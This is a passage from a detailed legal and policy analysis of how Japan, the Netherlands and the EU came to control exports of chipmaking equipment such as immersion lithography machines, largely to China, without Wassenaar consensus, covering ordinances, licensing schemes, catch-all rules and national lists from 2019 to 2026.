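
This evidence gives some support to both explanations for what held the allies back, law and political choice. It weakens any general claim that they had no legal means to control unlisted goods. But a power to sanction Russia over a war did not automatically let them require licenses for chipmaking equipment going to China.

### Why the route did not carry over to China

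The invasion gave governments a reason to act against Russia that they lacked for the chip controls. For Japan, the difference was partly legal. The clause it used for the Russia controls required an international effort for peace to which Japan could contribute, and in October 2022 only the United States had adopted the chip controls. Japan might have argued that joining the United States would create such an effort, but this would have stretched the clause's meaning. The security clause in Article 48(1) was a more natural basis for chip controls. In the EU, the lack of a comparable event was mainly a political obstacle, because the treaties do not require an invasion before the Council can impose sanctions.

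South Korea's situational licence could probably have covered chips at least as easily as it covered cars. A minister who adopted the American reasoning linking chips to weapons of mass destruction would have had a better argument for controlling chips than for controlling batteries. The notice had no provision for China, but the ministry could amend it.

The need for unanimity was a legal obstacle only for the EU. EU sanctions required agreement among 27 governments instead of all 42 Wassenaar members, which was much easier to reach when Russia was the target and had no vote. Any one of the 27 could have blocked similar sanctions on China. The most important European chipmaking equipment also came largely from the Dutch company ASML, so the other members would have had to declare a foreign policy against China mainly to restrict Dutch exports. Japan and South Korea could act through their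 cabinets or ministers, so the need for unanimity cannot explain why they held back.

The Russia sanctions were also very broad. The Commission advised exporters that there was generally no point in applying for permission if their sales fell outside the listed exceptions. Governments that wanted to keep selling most chips and machines to China, and to judge the sensitive cases individually, would not have wanted a ban like that. Sanctions can be narrower, though. The EU's 2014 measures banned dual-use goods only for Russian military users, and required prior authorisation for certain oil technology rather than banning it. The Council could have written a similarly narrow measure for one type of lithography machine, but it would still have had to call it a sanction against China, and careful drafting could not have made that neutral.

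Retaliation was probably the most important difference, since it affected all three. China was a much larger trading partner than Russia and had major South Korean chip factories, so the threats that Allen and Goldston report were credible. American pressure could push the other way, as it had when South Korea sought its exemption in March 2022. Countries that matched the American controls on Russia freed their exporters from American licensing within days, and those exporters lost a fairly small market. The Chinese market was far larger, and the United States did not set out its main exemption test for allied chipmaking equipment until 2024.

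## Japan, 2023: adding 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment by order

In July 2023 Japan began requiring a licence to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to any destination, although none of them were on a multilateral regime's control list. It used the ordinary security clause of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, not the approval clause it had used against Russia. The trade ministry, METI, made the change by amending one of its own ordinances, which did not require a cabinet order or a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament.

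### From the Act down to the threshold

| Layer | Who adopts it | What it settles | Changed in 2023? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, Articles 25 and 48 | The Diet | The ground on which the government may require a licence | No |
| Export Trade Control Order (goods) and Foreign Exchange Order (technology) | The cabinet | Broad headings and destinations | No |
| Ordinance on goods and technologies | The METI minister | Technical specifications under each heading | Yes |
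| Circulars and guidelines | METI | Interpretation, paperwork, bulk licences | Yes |

Article 48(1) covers goods, and Article 25(1) covers technology for designing, manufacturing or using them. The articles don't list any items themselves, but require the minister's permission for whatever the cabinet specifies as "hindering the maintenance of international peace and security". They took this form in the 1987 reform, and the UN disarmament office's *Outline of national laws, regulations and decrees* includes them in English.

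The cabinet lists the controlled goods and regions in a table. Article 1 of the *Export Trade Control Order* (Japanese Law Translation, 1949) requires exporters to get permission to send the goods in the table's middle column to the regions in its right-hand column. According to *What Is Japan's Export Trade Control Order?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, rows 1 to 15 contain the list-based controls and apply to all regions, and row 16 is the catch-all control. The Foreign Exchange Order has a parallel table for technology that uses the same row numbers.

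The headings in the cabinet's table are broad, and METI's ordinance specifies which items they control. Row 7, on electronics, already included equipment for manufacturing or testing semiconductor devices, and the ordinance described 10 categories of it. METI added 23 more, making 33. Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang (2023), in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, point out that METI did this without changing the Act or the cabinet order, because the heading was already broad enough.

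METI published its draft on 31 March 2023 and took public comments until 29 April. It issued the final ordinance and amended guidelines on 23 May, and the controls took effect on 23 July.

### What the new entries catch

Baker McKenzie (2023) sorts the 23 entries by manufacturing step. Eleven are for depositing thin films on the silicon wafer, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for annealing (heat treatment) and one for inspection. A few entries cover items other than wafer-processing machines, such as pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the patterned mask in an EUV lithography machine. METI also controlled software designed for using the new items, as well as technology for designing, making and using them. Nakagawa and colleagues observe that the list consists mainly of equipment in which Japanese industry is strong.

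One lithography entry deals with the immersion machine that escaped the Wassenaar list by five nanometres. It applies to machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, exactly where the Wassenaar wavelength test stops, and it sets this condition:

0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45 nanometres

Japan kept Wassenaar's limit of 45 nanometres but replaced the constant 0.35 with 0.25. For the immersion machine, whose aperture is about 1.35, the result drops from roughly 50 nanometres to 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36, so the machine needs a licence. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres, the rule covers any machine with an aperture above about 1.07. A lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so the entry covers immersion machines but not older "dry" ones.

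METI fitted the thresholds in two of the etching entries closely to particular kinds of chip. One covers wet etching equipment that removes silicon germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon. Manufacturers need this selectivity to make gate-all-around transistors, the newest design for logic chips, because they etch away layers of silicon germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon. The other, subject to further conditions, covers equipment that can cut features into insulating material that are less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Flash memory with many stacked layers needs holes of that shape.

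These controls are list-based, so whether a Japanese exporter needs a licence depends on the machine's specifications, not on how advanced the customer's factory is. The exporter needs a licence for a listed machine even if the customer makes older types of chip, but can normally ship an unlisted machine to the most advanced factory in China without one. Japan had matched part of the American rule's coverage of machines, but it had no equivalent of the American end-use control.

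### Simpler licences for 42 destinations

A licence requirement for all destinations would have been a nuisance for trade with friendly countries, so METI softened it through bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once. Nakagawa and colleagues set out who could use which:

- For a group of trusted countries that includes the United States, exporters could use either of two broad bulk licences.
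- For a further group of destinations, they could use only the broad licence that requires an internal compliance programme.
- For China and others, they could use only a bulk licence tied to one customer with whom they had a continuing relationship. Without one, they had to apply for each export.
- For North Korea and similar destinations, no bulk licence was available.

The two favoured groups together contain 42 destinations. Japan drew up the groups itself, and they are not the same as Wassenaar's 42 members. They include Taiwan, which does not belong to Wassenaar, and cannot include Japan itself, a Wassenaar member.

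METI controlled the technology for designing or manufacturing the newly listed equipment more strictly than the equipment itself. Even for exports to the United States, exporters could use only the customer-specific bulk licence. METI was apparently less concerned about allies owning the machines than about anyone learning to build them.

This arrangement put the different treatment of China in the licensing guidelines, the lowest layer of the system. The ordinance describes machines and mentions no country, but the guidelines make selling a machine to China slower and less certain than selling the same machine to the Netherlands. The licensing requirement was not a ban, and China still bought around half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024.

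### The denial that Japan had China in mind

METI said the controls were for maintaining international peace and security, the ground given in the Act. Allen and Goldston quote the minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, as saying at a press conference in March 2023, "We do not have one particular country in mind with these measures."

Japan's controls apply regardless of destination. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the three main documents, notes this in its introduction, where it also mentions press speculation about China. Still, it is hard to believe that the controls were not aimed at China. Japan had reportedly reached a deal with the United States and the Netherlands earlier that year, and Nakagawa and colleagues state that Washington had asked Japan and the Netherlands for restrictions similar to its own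 on China.

Article 48(1) refers to exports to a "specified region", so the cabinet could legally have limited the control to China. Row 7 applied to all regions, however, so the cabinet would have had to amend its order. It would also have had to say publicly that chipmaking equipment was dangerous in Chinese hands. With a country-neutral control, METI could act alone and leave the question of China to individual licensing decisions. Neutrality was easier both legally and diplomatically, and the public explanation does not show how much each reason mattered.

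### The April 2024 report on the limits of the regimes

METI published a fuller rationale a year later in its *Interim Report of the Subcommittee on Security Export Control Policy* (2024). The advisory subcommittee met five times between November 2023 and April 2024 and concluded that the non-proliferation approach to export controls had reached a turning point.

The full Japanese text gives several reasons, including the kind of buyer Wassenaar was designed to stop. Its members had in mind regional conflicts involving states without their own arms industry, or terrorists buying finished weapons. Controlling the most sensitive items was enough to keep weapons from such buyers. But a state with a strong industrial base can buy technology that is unfinished or no longer leading-edge, develop it at home and put it to military use later. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made states the main concern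 again, and Russia was itself a Wassenaar member.

The subcommittee also doubted that performance thresholds were sufficient on their own. Drones in Ukraine carried electronic parts that anyone could buy in a shop, and no threshold separates the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. Controlling every dual-use item was also unrealistic, so the subcommittee wanted controls to focus on high-risk transactions.

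Wassenaar's membership was also a problem. The system relied on countries with sensitive technology joining and agreeing to control exports of the same items to countries without it, but China and Israel now had such technology and were not members. Member governments also found it increasingly difficult to agree on how emerging technologies might affect security, so adding items took longer.

A Wassenaar member may refuse to license the sale of a listed item to a country outside the group and notify the other members. Another member with the same technology can still license the sale without consulting the government that refused. The nuclear, chemical and missile regimes have a "no undercut" rule that requires consultation first, but Wassenaar does not.

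The subcommittee did not want Japan to give up on the regimes or to copy American practice. It warned that if countries relied heavily on unilateral and extraterritorial measures, controls would become less effective and exporters could no longer predict them. It recommended working with smaller groups of countries to supplement the regimes:

- When technical discussion of an item in a regime has matured and many members agree that it needs control, but consensus fails for political or other reasons, Japan should start controlling it together with allies.
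- When an emerging technology raises urgent concerns, Japan should act with the other countries that have it, without waiting for a regime discussion to mature.
- Japan should coordinate licensing decisions with allies, including decisions on some unlisted items.
- It should cooperate more closely with countries outside the regimes.

The 2023 controls look most like the arrangement for urgent cases, since the three countries in the reported deal all had major makers of chipmaking equipment. The subcommittee said the controls complemented Wassenaar and that the government had taken account of related countries' export controls. It thus presented a step Japan had taken under American pressure as part of a general policy. The rationale may still have been sincere, since the same subcommittee had called for more agile controls that relied as little as possible on unilateral measures in 2021,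 more than a year before the American chip rules.

### More items, and a vaguer reference to the regimes

In September 2024 Japan added controls on certain scanning electron microscopes and on technology for designing or making gate-all-around transistors. On 31 January 2025 METI published a draft that would add 21 items related to advanced chipmaking equipment and quantum computing. China's Ministry of Commerce accused unnamed countries of abusing export controls to suppress its chip industry, and reserved the right to respond.

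Lawyers and analysts disagreed about how to interpret this change. 松本 and 田村 (2025), in *外為法上の輸出規制におけるキャッチオール規制の制度改正およびリスト規制品目への先端半導体関連等の21品目の追加*, treat additions to the list as an annual routine that follows developments in Wassenaar and the other regimes. Allen and Goldston see the 21 items as further alignment with the United States.

One Japanese character makes METI's own explanation ambiguous. On 25 March 2025 the cabinet approved an order with the same title as the January draft, apparently the part of the package that needed cabinet approval. METI's English announcement, *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2025), gives the order's purpose as implementing "agreements concluded within the International Export Control Regimes". The Japanese announcement refers to 合意等 ("agreements etc.") at regime meetings, which leaves room for items that members had discussed but not agreed. Japanese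 officials use the suffix constantly, so it is weak evidence on its own. But that same month the chair of an industry committee at the export control centre CISTEC described the sources of Japan's new controls in similar terms, listing agreements among some regime members that complement the regimes, and talks among like-minded countries with particular technologies such as chipmaking (CISTEC, 2025).

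The cabinet had to act this time because some of the items had no existing heading. The order created new headings for cryogenic cooling equipment, certain silicon and germanium materials, and metal 3D printers. (The English announcement calls the printers "equipment for manufacturing metal layers", which could be mistaken for a chipmaking tool.) Whether the cabinet has to act therefore depends on how well a new item fits the existing headings, not on whether a regime has agreed to control it.

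The latest change to the main list took effect on 14 February 2026. It added items including powders of certain alloys and modules containing large field-programmable chips, whose circuits the user can reconfigure. It also rewrote the entry for powerful processors. Previously, a processor needed a licence if it met the American chip rule's data-transfer condition and had a total processing performance, calculated as in that rule, of at least 6,000.

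The new wording drops the data-transfer condition. METI's slides on the amendments describe this as a correction of wording, but the change extends the control to fast processors with slower connections to other chips. The new wording also drops a separate provision for analogue processors, so the entry did not widen in every respect. Japan's threshold was still higher than the 4,800 that the United States set in October 2022. The slides attribute several other changes to regime texts, including an Australia Group text for the change on drying equipment, but cite none for the changes on processors or programmable modules.

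METI proposed the next round on 19 October 2026. According to Hamamoto, it would revise the entries for oscilloscopes and add 3D printers for making explosive devices, among other changes. In late November the draft still had no adoption date.

### A catch-all that reaches ordinary exports to China

The list changes did not cover older machines or ordinary components going to a worrying customer. Japan had had a catch-all control for conventional weapons since 2008, but it was weak for most destinations. For countries under a UN arms embargo, exporters needed a licence if they knew that unlisted goods were for conventional weapons. For China, which is under no UN embargo, they needed one only if METI had told them so individually in an "inform" notice. The catch-all did not apply to exports to trusted countries, known as Group A.

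The subcommittee found that this rewarded companies for keeping quiet. METI invited exporters to discuss doubtful sales in advance, but a company that did so risked an inform notice, while a competitor that never asked could go ahead with a similar sale. The United States and the EU already sometimes required a licence based on what the exporter knew, including for some destinations without a UN embargo.

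METI published a draft reform on the same day as the 21 items. It divided row 16 of the table in two. One part names products with a high risk of military use, including some semiconductors and machine tools, and the other covers nearly everything else. An exporter sending a named product to China has to check both the use and the buyer. The subcommittee had sketched the procedure:

1. If the product is not one of the named kinds, the exporter needs no licence unless METI sends a notice.
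2. If it is, and the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for conventional weapons, the exporter must apply.
3. If the buyer denies this but has made weapons or plans to, the exporter compares the deal with a published list of warning signs, such as a customer who refuses routine installation or maintenance, and applies if any of them fits.

The reform also let METI send inform notices for exports to the trusted countries in Group A, because goods had been reaching Russia through them. Hamamoto dates this power to 9 October 2025 and describes the divided row 16 as part of the current order.

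The new catch-all changes little for the Chinese factory making phone processors if the factory has no connection with weapons. If the factory also supplies an arms manufacturer, an exporter who knows this may now need a licence for a named product that is not on the main list. The control still depends on evidence about the customer, but METI has begun to supply more of it. In January 2025 it added more than ten Chinese companies to its published list of foreign end users of concern.

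METI separately tightened the rules for transferring technology. CISTEC describes a scheme, in draft by September 2024, under which companies must tell METI before certain transfers of important technology, for example when building a factory abroad. The company and METI then discuss the risk, and METI can require a licence application if they cannot resolve it. On 30 November 2026 METI added eight technologies to the reporting list, including light sources for lithography, with effect from 30 January 2027.

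### Whether Japan needed a new law

Japan needed only to decide to control chipmaking equipment, because the Act had given the government the legal power since 1987. The timing suggests that legal procedure was not the main cause of delay. Japan's controls took effect about 41 weeks after the American rule of 7 October 2022. The legal procedure, from the draft ordinance to its entry into force, took 16 of those weeks. During the other 25, the government was deciding what to do, negotiating with its partners and working out the technical entries.

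An exporter could have challenged the ordinance in court. Article 1 of the Act calls for only the minimum necessary control of foreign transactions, and a company might have argued that a machine for making phone chips does not hinder international peace. But the Nikkoten ruling would be little help, because parliament has since added the security ground that the Act lacked in 1969. A challenger today would have to dispute the government's security judgment, which is a much harder case to win.

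The subcommittee took much the same view of the Act's capacity. It mostly proposed measures that the government could carry out quickly by making the fullest use of the existing Act. It left for later whether Japan should rethink the Act's purposes, and noted that the American statute also serves foreign policy and the defence industrial base, while Japanese controls had concentrated on preventing military use. CISTEC returned to this part of the report in a June 2025 paper on behalf of industry, which mainly wanted simpler rules.

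The Act is less suited to matching the American controls on people and companies. Allen and Goldston find that Japan can control services only when they relate to weapons of mass destruction. Article 25 covers technology for using a listed machine, so advice on running one can require a licence, but this falls far short of the American control on services. The subcommittee considered the related problem of Japanese engineers who take their skills to foreign employers. It concluded that trade controls alone could not solve this problem, and that any restriction would have to respect people's freedom to move and to choose an occupation.

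When the Diet amended the Act in June 2026, it left the wording of Article 48 as it was.

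## The Netherlands, 2019 to 2025: from a listed machine to a national list

On 1 September 2023, about six weeks after Japan's controls took effect, the Netherlands began requiring a licence to export certain immersion lithography machines and a few other kinds of chipmaking equipment. The rule mattered most to ASML, which makes both of the machines the Chinese phone-chip factory ordered in the earlier example. The Dutch government had kept the newer machine out of China since 2019 without changing any law, but it had to write a new rule before it could restrict the older one.

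Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines were on the Wassenaar list and therefore also in Annex I, the common EU list, so ASML could not ship one to China without the Dutch authorities' approval. From 2019 the authorities withheld it, in line with an informal understanding with Japan and the United States that the Semiconductor Industry Association described. They did not need proof that the customer made weapons, because EU law requires licensing authorities to consider national foreign and security policy, which gives them wide room to refuse. They could also block a sale by leaving the application unanswered.

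Immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, were unlisted, so the government had no application to refuse or ignore.

### What EU law leaves to the member states

The current rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Union, 2021). Article 3 requires a licence for everything in Annex I, and an exporter may also need one for an unlisted item under Articles 4, 5, 9 or 10. Article 5 covers surveillance technology, but the other three could all apply to a lithography machine.

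Article 4 is the catch-all. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities have informed it that an unlisted item is or may be intended for one of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, which includes using production or test equipment to make arms
- parts for arms that someone exported from the EU illegally.

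An exporter who knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. Article 4(3) lets a member state require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. This lowers the standard of evidence but adds no new uses, so a member state could not rely on it to control exports to a factory that everyone agrees makes phone processors.

The embargo condition may also not cover China. The regulation counts only embargoes based on a Council decision or common position, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution, but the EU's 1989 embargo on China was a political declaration by heads of government.

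Article 9 avoids these problems. It lets a member state ban exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence for them, to protect human rights or public security, including by preventing terrorism. The control applies to the item itself, so the state needs no evidence about any buyer. It must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give precise reasons, but it does not need their consent. The limits come mainly from the 1995 Werner and Leifer rulings, which require any restriction to be proportionate.

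Article 10, added in 2021, lets one member state use another's list. If the Netherlands lists a machine under Article 9 and the Commission publishes the Dutch list, a German company selling the same machine needs a licence only if the German authorities inform it that the machine is or may be intended for a use that raises public security concerns. Article 10 therefore works like a catch-all limited to items on another member state's list. It covers a much wider range of uses than Article 4, but officials still have to single out an exporter and a sale.

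### Why the government did not wait for Wassenaar

The foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the controls on 8 March 2023 in *Wapenexportbeleid*, a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2023). She wrote that the government preferred multilateral controls because they were the most effective, and that it would submit proposals to Wassenaar. But she thought consensus there was unlikely, since Russia could block a proposal. The government considered the matter urgent, so it would set up a national list at the same time.

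Proposals to Wassenaar are confidential, according to the letter, so outsiders cannot check whether Russia did object. The prediction was reasonable a year into the war in Ukraine. It explains why the government acted outside the regime, but not why it wanted to control these machines. Without naming the United States or China, Schreinemacher cited advances in technology and the geopolitical context as reasons for the controls, and added that talks with international partners had also shown a need for national measures.

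The letter also sets out the policy, in place since December 2022, for individual licensing decisions. Officials would judge each application against three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction, avoiding undesirable long-term strategic dependencies, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. Only the first is plainly a matter of public security as Article 9 uses the term. A refusal based only on technological leadership would look much like industrial policy, and a court applying the 1995 rulings might not accept it.

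Schreinemacher also wrote that other member states could use Article 10 to follow the Dutch measure, but she doubted they would do so soon. Few countries had this equipment, so most had no direct reason to act, and no one had ever used the provision. The government had already explained its plans to the Commission and other member states and sought their support.

### The order of June 2023

Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree already let the minister control unlisted dual-use goods on the grounds in Article 9 of the EU regulation, so she did not need a new statute. She signed the order on 23 June 2023 without a parliamentary vote, and the government gazette published it a week later as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023).

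The central provision is one sentence, which forbids anyone to export advanced chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands without the minister's licence. An annex describes the equipment:

- certain lithography machines
- machines that deposit, a layer of atoms at a time, the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches
- machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon germanium at 685 °C or below, and that can also clean the wafer and protect it between steps
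- machines that fill gaps less than 25 nanometres wide between metal lines with insulating material, without leaving holes
- pellicles for EUV lithography and the equipment for making them.

The annex also covers specially designed parts and accessories, and related software and technology. The government therefore gained some control over repairs to machines already in China, at least where the repair needed a specially designed part.

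The order sets two conditions for lithography machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more. The first is the same minimum feature size test that Japan uses, and ASML's immersion machines meet it.

The second condition is that the machine's maximum overlay error is 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the same wafer. It matters because a factory making advanced chips with an immersion machine has to expose the same layer several times, and the exposures must line up. Machines covered by the order needed a licence from September 2023, but one with an overlay error of 2.0 nanometres could still go to China without one.

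(The annex also mentions machines with wavelengths below 193 nanometres, which would include EUV. This added little, because the annex excludes anything already in the corresponding part of Annex I. The government dropped the line in 2024.)

An exporter applies to Dutch customs and must name the destination, the recipient and the end user. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and later withdraw it for reasons of foreign and security policy. The government expected 24 applications at first and about 20 a year after that, from very few companies.

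The explanatory note gives the public security case that Article 9 requires. It says advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to high-end weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction, so the government needs to check the end user and end use before equipment for making such chips leaves the country. The note adds that uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies, but doesn't specify them. These may include the concern about strategic dependencies.

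### Neutral wording as a choice

The order names no country and applies to every destination outside the EU. The government called it "country-neutral" in its announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023).

Japan's trade ministry had a procedural reason for neutral wording, because naming China would have required the cabinet to amend its own order. The Dutch minister had no such reason, since Article 9 allows controls on exports to particular countries and the Netherlands already had some, including a licence requirement for sending 37 chemicals to Iraq. *Information Note* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Commission's overview of national measures, reports similar controls elsewhere, including German ones on heavy trucks for Iran and North Korea. The minister could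 have written a similar rule for China. Not naming China was a diplomatic choice, and the government gave up little by making it, because it could still treat China differently when it decided on licences.

A licence requirement did not have to mean refusal. When the government widened the controls a year later, it promised to judge applications case by case and said the measure was not an export ban (*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, Government of the Netherlands, 2024). Licensing authorities across the EU approve a great deal of trade with China. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the European Commission counted 487 refusals in 2024 across all dual-use items and destinations. China accounted for 25% of the value of exports under individual and general licences, more than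 any other country. These EU-wide figures do not show how the Dutch government handled applications for lithography machines.

### How long the law took

The Dutch controls took effect 47 weeks after the American rule of October 2022. The minister announced her plans after 22 weeks, published the order 16 weeks later, and gave exporters nine weeks' notice before it applied. The Article 9 power and the Dutch decree were both available throughout, so a lack of legal authority does not explain the wait before the announcement. Drafting technical entries takes time, and the government was also consulting ASML and other companies.

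Her successor, Reinette Klever, signed the next change, an extension, on 2 September 2024. The gazette printed it on 6 September and it took effect the next day, which shows how quickly the minister could act once the decision was made.

The law had one gap, in its coverage of software and technology. A company can export a design or a program by email, but the Strategic Goods Decree was written for goods. The 2023 order covered software and technology anyway. In 2024 the Netherlands amended its Strategic Services Act so that the minister could also use Article 9 for electronic transfers (Staatsblad, 2024). When Klever next revised the chip order, she added this act as a second legal basis and explained that it was legally cleaner. Officials had apparently come to doubt whether the decree was enough for such transfers.

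### Three extensions

| In force from | Main additions | Applications the government expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September 2023 | The original list | 24 at first, then 20 a year |
| 7 September 2024 | Less precise immersion machines | 9 at first, then 5 a year |
| 1 December 2024 | Fast processors, quantum computers, metal 3D printers | 4 at first, then 25 a year |
| 1 April 2025 | More deposition tools, cleaning and inspection tools, upgrades | No figure given |

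The September 2024 extension, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024), added immersion machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. The machine with an error of 2.0 nanometres now needed a licence too. Klever said that technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting this equipment, especially in the current geopolitical context. Her explanation was probably incomplete, because the follow-up American rule of October 2023 had used the same upper limit of 2.40 nanometres.

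Among its smaller changes, the same revision took equipment for making EUV pellicles off the list and loosened a temperature condition so that more deposition machines needed a licence. It also gave every entry a new code, because an update to Annex I had used the old codes for different products.

In October 2024 Klever issued a separate order, *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (Staatscourant, 2024), which went well beyond ASML's products. It covered quantum computers and their cooling equipment, metal 3D printers that monitor and correct their own work, certain etching machines, and technology for making gate-all-around transistors. It also covered finished chips, using the American rule's data-transfer condition and Japan's performance threshold of 6,000. The threshold applies to the combined score of a chip's processing units.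 In the order's example, two units that each perform 200 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers score 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400.

This order applied to all destinations outside the EU, but the government created a general licence, NL900, for exports to some of them. A company that met its conditions did not need to apply for an individual licence. Like Japan's bulk licences, NL900 treated countries differently under a neutral rule.

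Klever's reasons also went further than those for the first order. In a letter to parliament, *Nationale Veiligheid* (Klever, 2024), she put national security first but added that the measures could preserve a level playing field, since other countries had announced or introduced similar ones. The order was to take effect outside the government's usual dates for new rules for the same reason, as other EU countries had already acted. Fair competition, long a reason not to control an item alone, had become a reason to adopt controls that other countries already had.

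The extension of April 2025, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025), returned to chipmaking equipment. Its additions included machines for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and systems that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less on a patterned wafer. Another entry covered equipment that lets a controlled lithography machine process at least 1% more wafers per hour, which gave the government control over upgrades to machines that Chinese factories already owned. The extension also covered software that optimises the patterns on masks for DUV lithography.

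### What other member states did

Other EU countries soon had national controls of their own. The Commission published its first compilation of national control lists on 20 October 2023 (University of Liège, 2023). It contained the Dutch list and Spanish controls on quantum computing, 3D printing and other emerging technologies, according to *EU Compiling National Export Controls Lists* in the trade newsletter WTTL. France issued an order in February 2024 on quantum technologies and equipment for advanced electronics, and Germany added chip and quantum items to its national list in July 2024.

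According to the Commission's information note of May 2026, sixteen of the 27 member states have adopted the suspicion rule in Article 4(3), though Belgium has done so only in part of the country. Nineteen report using Article 9, but ten of them describe only a legal power to restrict unlisted items and name no items that they restrict.

| State | Licence on suspicion (Article 4(3)) | National controls on unlisted items (Article 9) |
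| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | No | Chipmaking equipment; some goods for particular countries |
| Germany | No | Chipmaking and quantum items; surveillance systems; vehicles and engines for particular countries |
| France | No | Quantum technologies and equipment for advanced electronics; helicopters; tear gas |
| Spain | No | Explosive-grade ammonium nitrate; anti-drone equipment; surveillance systems; chipmaking equipment and quantum computers |
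| Italy | Yes | Aircraft and drone engines for Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan |
| Finland | Yes | Fast processors and computers containing them |

The chipmaking and quantum items in the Spanish row come from the compilation that the Commission published in July 2026, which Maya Lester, a British barrister, summarises in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026). The May note's Spanish entry omits these items, although Spain already had quantum controls in 2023. Either the note was incomplete or Spain changed its list between the two publications.

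The lists differ in content and purpose. Italy's list appears to target drone engines, and three of its four destinations are former Soviet republics through which goods could reach Russia. Lithuania uses Article 9 to ban exports of a long list of goods, including integrated circuits and chipmaking machines, through its road crossings to countries outside the EU. Finland can also require a licence for any unlisted item whose use could significantly endanger public or national security, a power close to the general one that American officials have.

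France and Germany both seem to have had the power to control unlisted semiconductor items in January 2022, but not to have used it for chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's survey had listed both as having no national authority over such items. The Official Journal of the European Union cites a French decree of 2010 as the basis for the 2024 order, and France had already used that decree in 2014 to control helicopters and tear gas. For Germany, the journal cites the foreign trade ordinance that also supports the country's older national entries.

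### Did national lists split the single market?

National lists bring back part of the problem that the EU's common export rules were meant to solve. A company in one country may need a licence for a machine that its competitor across the border can sell without one, and an exporter with factories in several countries has to follow several lists.

Even lists with the same origin differed. Germany's entry for scanning electron microscopes that photograph chips is almost identical to the Dutch entry of October 2024, but it lacks the Dutch exemption for microscopes designed for the standard carriers that move wafers around a factory. Germany's entry also doesn't cover exports to a group of close partner countries, while a Dutch exporter had to use the general licence or apply for a licence.

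Article 10 lets other states join a national list, but it is a weak legal defence of such lists. It depends on a notice to an individual exporter, so it cannot give companies in two countries the same rule. It also works only after the Commission has published the list, which in the Dutch case happened seven weeks after the order took effect. Publication has also been patchy. Only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed to the July 2026 compilation, and for France the May note gives little more than the titles and dates of ministerial orders. An official in another state who wanted to rely on the French list would first have to find it, and might then have to argue that a title in the Official Journal counts as publication of a list.

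When the Netherlands wanted to match other member states in October 2024, it wrote a second national list under Article 9 instead of using Article 10. Its own minister had pointed to Article 10 in 2023 as the way for others to follow the Dutch. France and Germany also made their own lists. A government that wants its exporters to know in advance whether they need a licence has good reason to prefer a national list, but this approach increases the number of lists.

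The objection matters little in practice for ASML's machines, though, because ASML has no EU competitor in immersion lithography that could take the sale. A buyer might instead try to obtain a Dutch machine through another member state, because the Dutch order does not apply to sales within the EU. Article 11 of the regulation lets a state require a licence for such a sale if the seller or the authorities know that the item will leave the EU, a direct export would need a licence, and no one will process the item on the way. The Netherlands, Germany and Finland have adopted this rule, but France, Spain and Italy have not.

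The objection is much stronger for quantum computers and 3D printers, which companies in several member states produce. The Commission took it seriously enough to propose, in a January 2024 policy paper, a mechanism for coordinating new national lists and the addition of items to Annex I when the regimes had failed to agree on them in time. It added such items in 2025, and the Dutch government then repealed its October 2024 order entirely, because every item in it was now in Annex I. The repeal, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2025), also removed the most precise immersion machines from the Dutch chip order for the same reason. Machines with an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres stayed on the national list.

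## The European Union, 2025: putting items without Wassenaar consensus on the common list

The Dutch government could repeal its order of October 2024 because Annex I, the common EU list, now covered the same items. On 15 November 2025 Annex I began to cover quantum computers, fast processors and several kinds of chipmaking equipment, although Wassenaar had not agreed to control them. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a client alert from the law firm Hogan Lovells, presents this as a first for the annual update. The Commission made the change under a power that ties Annex I to the multilateral regimes, by treating a promise by all 27 member states as a commitment they had accepted as Wassenaar members.

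### A power to copy the regimes

Annex I fills about 250 pages of the Official Journal, and some of its technical entries change every year. The Council and the European Parliament would need years to pass a law for each change, so the 2021 dual-use regulation lets the Commission amend the list by delegated act, a regulation it adopts itself under powers the two legislators have given it. The Commission consults national experts and adopts the text, and Parliament and the Council then have two months to object. If neither does, the act becomes law in every member state.

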